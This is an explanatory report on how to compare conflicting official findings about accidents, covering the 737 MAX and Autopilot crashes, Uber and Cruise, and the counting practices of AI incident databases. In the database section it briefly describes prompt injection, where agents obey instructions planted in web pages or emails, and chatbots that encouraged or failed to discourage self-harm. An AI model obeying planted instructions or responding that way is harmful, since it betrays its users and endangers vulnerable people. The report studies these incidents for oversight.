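- the captain had kept trying to engage the autopilot, contrary to the stall procedure;
- he had corrected the stabilizer too little and had not reduced engine power;
- the airline had sent out information about MCAS after the Lion Air crash through an electronic document system, without checking that pilots had understood it.

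The NTSB likewise said the draft paid too little attention to human factors.

The Ethiopian investigators did consider the crew's actions. In the analysis that AeroInside quotes, they suggest that the captain may have wanted the autopilot because a bulletin issued after the Lion Air crash seemed to imply that the sensor problem arose only in manual flight. They note that pilots normally hold the electric switch for two or three seconds, and that the crew got no warning that the engines had failed to reduce power. They also had people try the hand wheel in a simulator, where it was extremely hard to turn at both 340 and 220 knots.

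But nearly all these explanations lead back to Boeing. The BEA wanted to know how the pilots' experience and the airline's training had affected what the crew did, especially before MCAS first activated. The first officer had only about 300 flying hours. The BEA was asking for more causes, some of them well beyond the cockpit, that the airline could address whatever happened to MCAS. John Lauber, an outside expert quoted in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, also thought the focus on Boeing meant missing safety lessons.

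It is less certain how much a different response would have helped. A Lion Air crew survived a similar malfunction the day before that airline's crash, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the flight 302 investigation thought pilot performance had played a greater role than the design. The BEA did not go that far in its comments, and the flight recorders cannot show what another crew would have done.

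On one point the foreign agencies had the better evidence. The Ethiopian bureau attributed the false reading to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The BEA says that wind tunnel tests, modelling and an analysis of how the sensor could break left only one possible explanation, that an object, most likely a bird, had hit it. The sensor's manufacturer did that work and had an obvious reason to blame a bird rather than a defect. Still, investigators presented the results in Addis Ababa in September 2019, and the American board complained in NTSB (2023) that the Ethiopian bureau's final report left them out.

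### How Annex 13 worked for flight 302

The comment procedure worked at first. From January 2021, the NTSB and BEA received and commented on a draft, and the Ethiopian bureau revised it. Neither agency thought the revision went far enough, and both then sent the comments they wanted in the appendix.

The Ethiopian bureau published its report on 23 December 2022 without appending the American and French comments. According to NTSB (2022), the report instead linked to an outdated version of the American comments, and the BEA says the same happened to its own. The NTSB also found significant changes that were not in the last draft it saw, so nobody outside Ethiopia had had the chance to comment on them. The BEA added that the published transcript of the cockpit recording left out passages showing the first officer's difficulties.

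In this case, Annex 13 gave the two agencies a right to be heard but no practical way to make the bureau comply, so they published their comments themselves, the NTSB on 27 December and the BEA a week later. That made the disagreement public, but anyone who reads only the official report still gets the wrong version of the disagreement.

### EgyptAir flight 990

National authorities had disagreed in a similar way over EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 that dived into the Atlantic off Massachusetts in October 1999, killing 217 people. Egypt was entitled to lead the investigation but handed it to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB concluded in 2002 that the relief first officer had caused the dive by moving the controls, but it did not determine why he did so. Egypt's civil aviation authority blamed a mechanical fault in the tail controls.

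The American finding was better supported. The NTSB tested the failures that Egypt proposed, and none reproduced the movements on the flight recorder. Because the recorder could not show what the pilot intended, the NTSB did not call the crash a suicide, although many people read its report that way.

### Where the differences came from

Access to evidence explains the Erebus split better than anything else. The captain's family gave Mahon facts that Chippindale did not have, and cross-examination gave him documents that the airline had not volunteered. Access to evidence explains very little about Challenger, since the House committee worked largely from the Rogers Commission's material. It explains even less about flight 302, where both sides had the same data because the BEA had read the recorders in its own laboratory under Ethiopian supervision.

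An inquiry's mandate affects how it words its findings. Mahon was instructed to examine people's duties, and he wrote about duties and their breach. But agencies with the same mandate can still disagree, as the three in the flight 302 investigation did while working under Annex 13 and its rule against blame.

Who appointed the investigators does not reliably predict what they find. Ethiopia's transport minister chose investigators who found almost nothing wrong with a state-owned airline. But New Zealand's government owned Air New Zealand when it appointed Mahon, and he condemned the airline. Chippindale criticised the aviation regulator, although his office belonged to the same ministry. The president appointed the Rogers Commission, which found fault with NASA, an agency that answered to him.

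National and commercial stakes explain the disagreements somewhat better. Each country in the flight 302 and EgyptAir disputes preferred the explanation that was easier on its own airline or manufacturer. The French agency, the BEA, is an exception. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, so commercial interest alone would have favoured blaming only MCAS, although a French company helps to make the 737 MAX's engines. The NTSB had also criticised the design process, recommending in September 2019 that American regulators re-examine the assumptions about how pilots would react. Indonesia's investigators found faults in the maintenance and the crew's handling of the Lion Air flight as well as in Boeing's design.

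The House committee also had a stake, since Congress had funded the shuttle and pressed for more launches. A finding about NASA's technical judgement was convenient for the committee. But it wrote that Congress and the White House had helped create the pressure to fly too often, which makes the rest of its report easier to trust.

The standard of proof mattered most when a finding threatened somebody's reputation. Chippindale was looking only for a probable cause, and Papers Past's *No ‘definite’ cause found for DC10 Erebus crash* reports him saying before publication that his report contained no definite one. Newspapers and the public soon dropped that qualification. Mahon could use the navigation records to find that officials had made a mistake, but to find that they had conspired to lie, he first needed to put the accusation to them. The issues listed in the Privy Council's *Peter Thomas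 Mahon Appellant and Air New Zealand Ltd. and Others Respondents* (1983) concern whether the facts fitted the finding and whether the people it would harm had an opportunity to answer.

The remaining differences come from method. Investigators who choose the last decisive event as the cause tend to focus on crews, while those who choose a condition that lasted throughout tend to focus on organisations or designs. Neither choice is an error, but a reader who sees only the headline cause will think the investigators disagreed about more than they did.

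### Questions to ask when two inquiries conflict

1. **What did each body have to decide?** A report on prevention may leave out negligence because nobody asked about it. The Australian review of the Medicare breach had a gap of this kind.
2. **Do they disagree about what happened, or only about which cause comes first?** Put the full lists of contributing factors side by side. If a cause is on both lists, the dispute is about emphasis.
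3. **What did one body see that the other did not?** Look for late witnesses, missing documents and anyone with an interest who chose what the investigators saw. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI decided how long the outside researchers had.
4. **Has anyone tested the disputed claim?** A simulator run or a cross-examination is worth more than a confident paragraph.
5. **How sure did the investigators need to be?** Check whether "probable" has disappeared from the press coverage, and whether the people they accused could reply.
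6. **What would each body have liked to find?** Give extra weight to findings that go against its interest, and check the others against the evidence.
7. **Where are the objections?** Look for them on the objecting agency's own website and check the date. The version in the official report may be old or missing.
8. **What would each finding have people change?** If the two sets of changes are compatible, there may be no need to choose. Boeing could redesign MCAS while Ethiopian Airlines improved its training. If they compete for the same money or time, ask which change would have stopped the accident even if nobody had made the other.

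## Comparing rival official findings on automated driving crashes

When a partly or fully self-driving car kills someone in the United States, several official bodies may judge the crash, and each answers a different question.

| Who judges | What they have to decide | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety | Does a line of vehicles have a defect that puts people at unreasonable risk? | A recall |
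| The NTSB, which also investigates air accidents | What probably caused this crash, and what would prevent another? | Recommendations, which nobody has to follow |
| A prosecutor | Did a person or company commit a crime, and is there proof beyond reasonable doubt? | Criminal charges |
| A civil jury | Who is more likely than not at fault, and in what shares? | Damages |

Official bodies can therefore conclude "no defect", "the design contributed" and "no crime" about the same crash without contradicting each other, although they do sometimes disagree.

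### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from traffic ahead, but the driver has to keep watching the road. A truck coming the other way turned left across Brown's path. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer at 74 mph, killing him.

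NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), automatic braking systems of the time could prevent rear-end collisions but could not reliably prevent collisions with crossing traffic. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed its system to brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target. NHTSA also calculated that Brown could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

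The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (September 2017) identifies the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It lists Autopilot's design, which "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task", as a contributing factor. Autopilot steered for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software did not enforce this.

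The two agencies agreed on nearly all of these facts. NHTSA also noted that drivers could turn Autopilot on anywhere. Much of the difference in their findings came from the different questions they had to answer. NHTSA was looking for a defect, so it checked for a trend across 43,781 cars and compared Tesla's braking with other manufacturers'. The NTSB had to explain one crash, and a design can contribute to a crash even if every manufacturer uses it.

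NHTSA and the NTSB also disagreed about how well Tesla had guarded against inattention. American law can treat a product as defective if its misuse is foreseeable, and NHTSA called distractions as long as Brown's "uncommon, but foreseeable". But it concluded that Tesla had dealt with the risk, partly because an update after the crash disabled Autopilot for the rest of a trip if the driver ignored its warnings. The NTSB thought checking for hands on the wheel was ineffective, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It also noted that the update still let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

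NHTSA's report therefore supports the lesson that drivers should read the manual and pay attention, while the NTSB's report supports the lesson that manufacturers should not count on drivers to do so. Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, added that very few owners read the manual and that the name "Autopilot" may suggest to them that they don't need to pay attention. NHTSA had treated the name as outside the scope of its investigation. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name in marketing was misleading.

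### The 40% claim

NHTSA's 2017 report also said that Tesla's crash rate had dropped by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The claim drew wide attention as an apparent official validation of Autopilot (Insurance Journal, 2019). NHTSA did not publish the data. Quality Control Systems, a Maryland company, requested them, sued, and received them 21 months after its request. It published its reanalysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

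The rates count crashes in which an airbag deployed:

| Cars counted | Before Autosteer | After Autosteer | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43,781, as NHTSA counted them | 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles | 192 crashes in 235.9 million miles | 39% lower |
| The 5,714 with complete mileage | 32 crashes in 42.0 million miles | 64 crashes in 52.8 million miles | 59% higher |

For most of the other cars, the data did not show the mileage at which Tesla had installed Autosteer. For some of them, NHTSA counted crashes before installation but no miles, which inflated the earlier crash rate. Without those 18 crashes, the rate fell by about 22% after installation instead of 39%.

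NHTSA left out almost 60 million miles, driven by another 8,881 cars, that could have come before or after Autosteer was installed. If all those miles came before installation, the crash rate rose by nearly half afterward; if they all came after, it fell by about 38%. The full data therefore cannot show whether the rate went up or down.

The 59% rise cannot safely replace the 40% fall, because it covers only 13% of the cars and Quality Control Systems would not vouch for the data. In its model, cars that had driven further were less likely to have crashed, which is odd. Both figures count all driving after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, and other safety features arrived during the same period. Quality Control Systems cites insurance research in which enabling Autopilot was associated with 13% fewer collision claims but no significant change in injury claims. It adds that by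 May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory".

### How NHTSA changed its view

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all of its roughly two million American cars with Autopilot. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists the recall's subject as "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse", which is close to what the NTSB said in 2017.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed a second, much larger investigation, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. The other 467 fell into three patterns. In the largest, 211 Teslas drove into something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal.

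According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of those, it had been visible for five seconds or more. In July 2023, a Tesla in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a truck turning across its path, much as Brown's car had seven years earlier.

NHTSA's 2017 report had already said that foreseeable misuse could be a defect, so this finding did not need a new legal theory. In 2017 the agency compared Tesla's automatic braking with other manufacturers' and found it typical. This time it had many more crashes to look at, and it compared how well each system kept drivers involved, calling Tesla "an industry outlier".

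The NTSB's account of Williston has held up better than NHTSA's. If the design let drivers stop paying attention, more crashes like it were likely, and more did happen. After another Tesla went under a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, the NTSB again named the design as a contributing factor and added Tesla's failure to limit where people could use the system.

However, without a crash rate, the count of 467 crashes does not show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. NHTSA said gaps in Tesla's data left that rate uncertain. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. NHTSA based its findings mainly on how the crashes had happened. A supporter of Autopilot can accept all of NHTSA's findings on weak controls and still believe the system prevents more crashes than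 it causes.

People have the same argument about Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving. In a letter, Senator Markey's office objects that Tesla compares its cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks modern safety features.

It is also unclear how much the recall helped. Tesla's remedy was a software update meant to improve the warnings. On the day NHTSA closed its main inquiry, it opened a further one into whether the update was adequate. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, but that figure doesn't measure how much the update helped.

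### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

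Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. The judge had already rejected a version of this argument before the trial (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). McGee admitted driving carelessly but testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. One of the main claims against Tesla was that the company should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it could not handle. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* traces this claim back to Brown's death.

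The size of the award depended heavily on who had been hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. In most states, a driver who sued over the same crash would have received nothing if the jury had divided fault the same way. So two juries can judge the car the same way and still reach opposite verdicts, one for Tesla in a driver's lawsuit and one against it in a bystander's.

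An earlier win for Tesla does not conflict much with this verdict either. A jury cleared the company over another fatal crash in 2023, but Fortune (2023) reports that Tesla disputed whether Autopilot was on in that case.

The judge upheld the Benavides verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was pending in July. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), citing the American site Electrek, reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, arguing that such large awards discourage useful innovation. That is a reason to limit what Tesla pays, but it is irrelevant to whether the design contributed to the crash.

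### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee who sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, was looking down towards her phone. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

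The local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). She thought the police should investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019). A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

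NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adopted that November, also named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

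Someone who follows only the criminal case will learn that an operator whose job is to watch the road must do so, which is true but would not have helped Uber much with its next operator. The NTSB's findings support the lesson that the company should expect operators' attention to drift and plan for it. Uber had done the opposite. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and that its testing unit had no formal safety plan.

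A third lesson concerns the software, which Uber revised after the crash. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Its engineers had already studied this crash when they made the revisions, so the claim is better evidence that they could have prevented this crash than that they would prevent a future one.

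Polk's decision does not show that Uber had behaved well, because a weak safety culture is not in itself a crime and a prosecutor has to prove every element of a specific offence. Polk may have thought that no law fitted, or that the evidence was too weak. Her office did not explain its reasons, according to a law firm's note on the case (Jones Day, 2019).

### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and came to a stop. It then began to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

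Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm brought in engineers from the consultancy Exponent. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. Cruise had already recalled 950 cars to correct this technical failure.

Cruise employees did not mention the dragging when they met officials from NHTSA and the California DMV the next morning, although by the law firm's count more than 100 people at Cruise already knew about it. The employees played a video, expecting the officials to see the dragging for themselves, but a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

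On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The later penalties were all for the misrepresentation. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise kept to the terms.

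The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no intent to deceive them. Cruise's later admission went further. Because Cruise commissioned the firm's report, the report's criticisms of the company deserve more trust than its conclusion about intent. However, the admission was part of a negotiated settlement, and no court tested it.

A critic of driverless cars may remember that one dragged a woman along the street, while a supporter may remember that a human driver hit her first and fled. Neither fact has much to do with the penalties. Cruise would still have had to correct the software if it had told the DMV everything that morning, and a company with the same attitude might have hidden its next problem even if the software had worked. The lesson about disclosure also applies to the Medicare breach, which involved completely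 different technology.

### Who investigates other AI incidents

NHTSA obtained Tesla's crash logs by subpoena, and the NTSB can also compel companies to hand over records. But only Tesla could retrieve the data from Brown's car. The NTSB warned that nobody could check such data independently without the manufacturer's help, and it asked for a standard set of records that investigators could read themselves.

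Most AI incidents outside transport have no such investigator, so OpenAI could set the terms of the outside study of the Hugging Face breach. The closest American precedent for an investigator of software incidents was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began examining major hacks in 2022. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

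In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. The main American state laws since then rely on companies to report their own incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither law creates an independent accident investigator. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code and training data to test the model, not to investigate accidents.

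The European Union's AI Act comes closer on access to logs. Companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, must keep logs and give them to the authorities on request. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027. The Medicare agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

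Australia's planned penalties would give AI companies a reason to say as little as possible. The NTSB reduces this problem by not assigning blame, and US federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages over the accidents they cover.

The Williston crash is also a reason to keep the investigator separate from the regulator. If the NTSB had been part of NHTSA, "no defect identified" might have remained the latest official finding on the crash for years. But an investigator that can only recommend changes may have to wait for them. The NTSB asked Tesla in September 2017 for a better way to keep drivers attentive, and the recall came more than six years later.

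## Reading AI incident databases: what they include, count and label

AI incidents have no official investigators, so the public learns about most of them through databases that editors or software build from news stories. Critics of AI can cite how fast these databases are growing, and defenders can cite how few entries they hold for a technology with billions of users. To judge either argument, a reader needs to know how incidents get into the databases.

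### The main collections

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions used by the best-known AI incident databases. The table adds who runs each database and what it records about causes.

| Collection | Who runs it | Where entries come from | What counts | What it records about cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | Public submissions, mostly news stories, which editors review | An "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system | Several sets of labels, including one for technical causes, but none covers every entry |
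| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | The OECD, a club of 38 mostly rich countries | News stories that software collects, with little human review | An event in which AI "directly or indirectly" leads to harm; hazards go in too | Labels for country, type of system and harm; a separate OECD reporting form asks about cause |
| AIAAIC Repository | An independent initiative that Charlie Pownall founded | News stories and public submissions | A sudden public event that causes or could cause harm | The issues a case raises, such as bias or privacy |
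| AI Incident Tracker | MIT FutureTech, a research group | Entries from the AI Incident Database, which a language model sorts | The same as the AI Incident Database | Whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether on purpose, and whether before or after release |

The definitions differ most on near misses. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC accept them, while the OECD requires actual harm for an incident and classifies potential harm as a hazard. If the agent in the Medicare portal opened no individual records, an editor at the AI Incident Database can still record a near harm, but someone applying the OECD's definition has to identify an actual harm or call the breach a hazard.

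The MIT tracker relabels events from the AI Incident Database, so a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

An entry also doesn't establish that an incident happened as described. According to its editorial guide, the AI Incident Database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". Before re-running reported AI agent incidents in simulations, Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could find for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two others conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. They had collected these records themselves, but the AI Incident Database relies on similar reports, so it probably has a similar share of small errors.

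### Deciding what is an AI incident

A run of technology failures in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide what belongs in a database. On 11 November Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down around the world. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government saw "zero" indication that this outage and those that followed were linked, or that criminals had caused them. According to an earlier version of their story, Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade.

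ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the other explanations. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all flights in the United States, after replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable sent more data into its network than an older system could handle. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The National Security Agency also had an outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told lawmakers that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes".

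AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that organisations are rushing to fix them, and a rushed fix can break something else. Clayton attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching, and nobody in government reported that an AI system had malfunctioned. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks gave a similar explanation. Chase's "software bug" fits this explanation, since a hurried patch could have contained one. However, Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything".

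Whether these outages were AI incidents depends on how broadly one reads "indirectly" in the OECD's definition, which covers the use of an AI system that indirectly disrupts critical infrastructure. If an AI tool found the flaw and the fix took down the NSA's systems, that outage arguably qualifies. The grounding of flights does not, because nobody has connected the new cables with AI. A critic who adds all five outages to the record is therefore overcounting, though a defender may also be wrong to leave them all out.

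Another fair complaint from the defender is that a database of incidents has no entry for an attack that never took place. If the patches stopped criminals from using the flaws, AI also prevented some harm, which the database leaves out.

Which incidents a database includes can also determine which cause looks most important. Of the 199 agent incidents that Wang and colleagues considered suitable for re-running, the largest group (82) involved prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that someone has planted in a web page, email or other outside text. But 89 of the 199 were demonstrations in which researchers attacked a product to show that it was possible. Among the 72 incidents that harmed someone in ordinary use, only two were prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. Leaving out the demonstrations therefore changes the apparent main danger from attackers to the agents' own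 mistakes.

### One event or several

Editors next have to decide where one incident stops and another begins. The AI Incident Database separates reports (the source documents) from incidents (the events they describe). In one of its earliest entries, an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One report's headline mentions 54 workers needing treatment and another's mentions 24 going to hospital, but the database groups both reports under one incident.

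Editors attach each new report to an incident by hand, which leaves room for subjective judgement, as Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*. They trained software to rank existing incidents by how closely each resembles a new report. The rankings could save editors time and make them more consistent, but the software would also reproduce the editors' habits because it was trained on their earlier decisions.

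An editor could count the Medicare breach as one incident, because one company's agent was doing one task, or as several, because OpenAI also described attempts on other Australian bodies. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations could likewise be recorded as a single failure by one company or as more than 100 incidents. Critics benefit when events are split into more incidents, and defenders benefit when they are merged. Sidhu and colleagues list when to split or merge incidents among the field's open problems, along with how to count harm when one model affects many people a little.

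In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matching entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and stories about the problem in general, three cases remained, with four people harmed.

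The AI Incident Database returned only 12 matches for the same year, but their estimated harm count was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that count came from two entries that did not describe individual cases. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The 2025 figure could therefore be 4, 12, 77 or more than 100,000, depending on the database and what someone counts.

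### What reaches the news

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. They warn that the collection is not a representative sample, because journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, people submit only a small fraction of what journalists publish, and nearly all submissions are in English. Harms that build up slowly or do not yet have a name are likely to be missing.

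The interests of a few people also affect the collection. A handful of submitters, mostly current or former editors, have each contributed hundreds of reports. Seven incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit. The number of reports per incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, is a poor measure of public attention. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

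Tesla crashes give some idea of what the database is missing. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents about Tesla crashes in it, while NHTSA's second Autopilot investigation identified 467 relevant crashes. The comparison is rough because an entry can cover more than one crash, but the database probably includes only a small minority of these crashes. They happened on public roads, often with police reports. Coverage is likely to be worse for an unfair loan decision if the applicant never learns that an algorithm made it.

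The date an entry was added can also mislead, because the incident may have happened years earlier. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed five recent additions. Two concerned American police officers who had used a licence-plate reader system to follow women they were or had been involved with, and one of the officers was arrested in 2022. A third concerned a 2024 knife attack in Zürich, which the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. Anyone who charts entries by date added will count these older events as part of a rise in 2026.

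### Counts without a denominator

To get an incident rate, you divide the number of incidents by a denominator, the amount of use. Aviation has good data on use. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in air travel deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

Even in aviation, some collections of reports can't be used to calculate a rate. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential accounts of things that went wrong to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA warns users not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports, because people choose whether to report and nobody knows how many choose not to. The number of reports is only a minimum for how many times a problem happened. The same warning applies to AI incident databases, with the added difficulty that their reports usually come from news coverage.

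Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that can push a count up, which fit into a simple formula:

**recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone records**

Suppose a database records 50 incidents with AI agents in one year and 100 in the next, while use of the agents grows from 10 million tasks to 40 million:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
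| Recorded incidents | 50 | 100 |
| Tasks | 10 million | 40 million |
| Recorded incidents per million tasks | 5 | 2.5 |

The number of incidents has doubled, while the rate per task has halved. A critic who says agents are doing more harm and a defender who says each task has become safer can both be right. The total matters more to people who deal with the damage, such as a security agency deciding how many investigators to hire, while the rate matters more to someone deciding whether to use an agent.

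Both calculations assume that the database records the same share of incidents each year. If it recorded 10% in the first year and 20% in the second, there were 500 incidents each year, and the incident rate fell to a quarter of what it was. If it recorded 20% and then 5%, incidents rose from 250 to 2,000, and the rate doubled. The recorded counts and the number of tasks are the same in both cases, so knowing how much people use a system is not enough to tell whether the rate rose or fell.

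Real counts of agent incidents have grown even faster. In Wang and colleagues' collection, suitable incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. But people also gave agents far more work in 2026, and journalists had become much more interested in them. Without figures for either change, we cannot tell from the rise whether agents became more or less careful.

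### The SORT framework

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having people state their question before they count. Their framework, SORT, has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

Researchers then estimate how harm and exposure changed between two periods, and label the problem according to the result. It is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if both fall. If the data are too poor, the researchers are supposed to say so and stop.

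For their main example, they asked how many conversations with American users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm led a chatbot to encourage those thoughts, or fail to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
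| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

They classify the problem as mitigating. Bad responses went up by two thirds, but conversations tripled.

The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures for its own models. The researchers used these figures to estimate that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They then assumed that other companies' chatbots responded badly at the same rates. OpenAI's percentages came from conversations it described as challenging, so they may be too high for ordinary ones. The rate may still have fallen, but a critic who does not trust OpenAI to grade its own models has no reason to accept that it did.

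The researchers allow for some of this by including rough margins of error. They put the chance that the problem is easing at 59%, that it is escalating at 10%, and that the data are inconclusive at 32%. They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams with the same method, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts mostly go unreported.

SORT makes opponents state what they disagree about, though it will not make them agree. In the chatbot example, they can argue about whether 8% is believable, which someone could test, instead of whether 77 entries is a lot.

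### Do people agree on the cause?

Databases that label causes depend on coders, the people or AI models who read each entry and choose a label. Researchers check coders by having two of them label the same incidents separately. Simple percentage agreement is too generous, since two coders who guess will sometimes match. Kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

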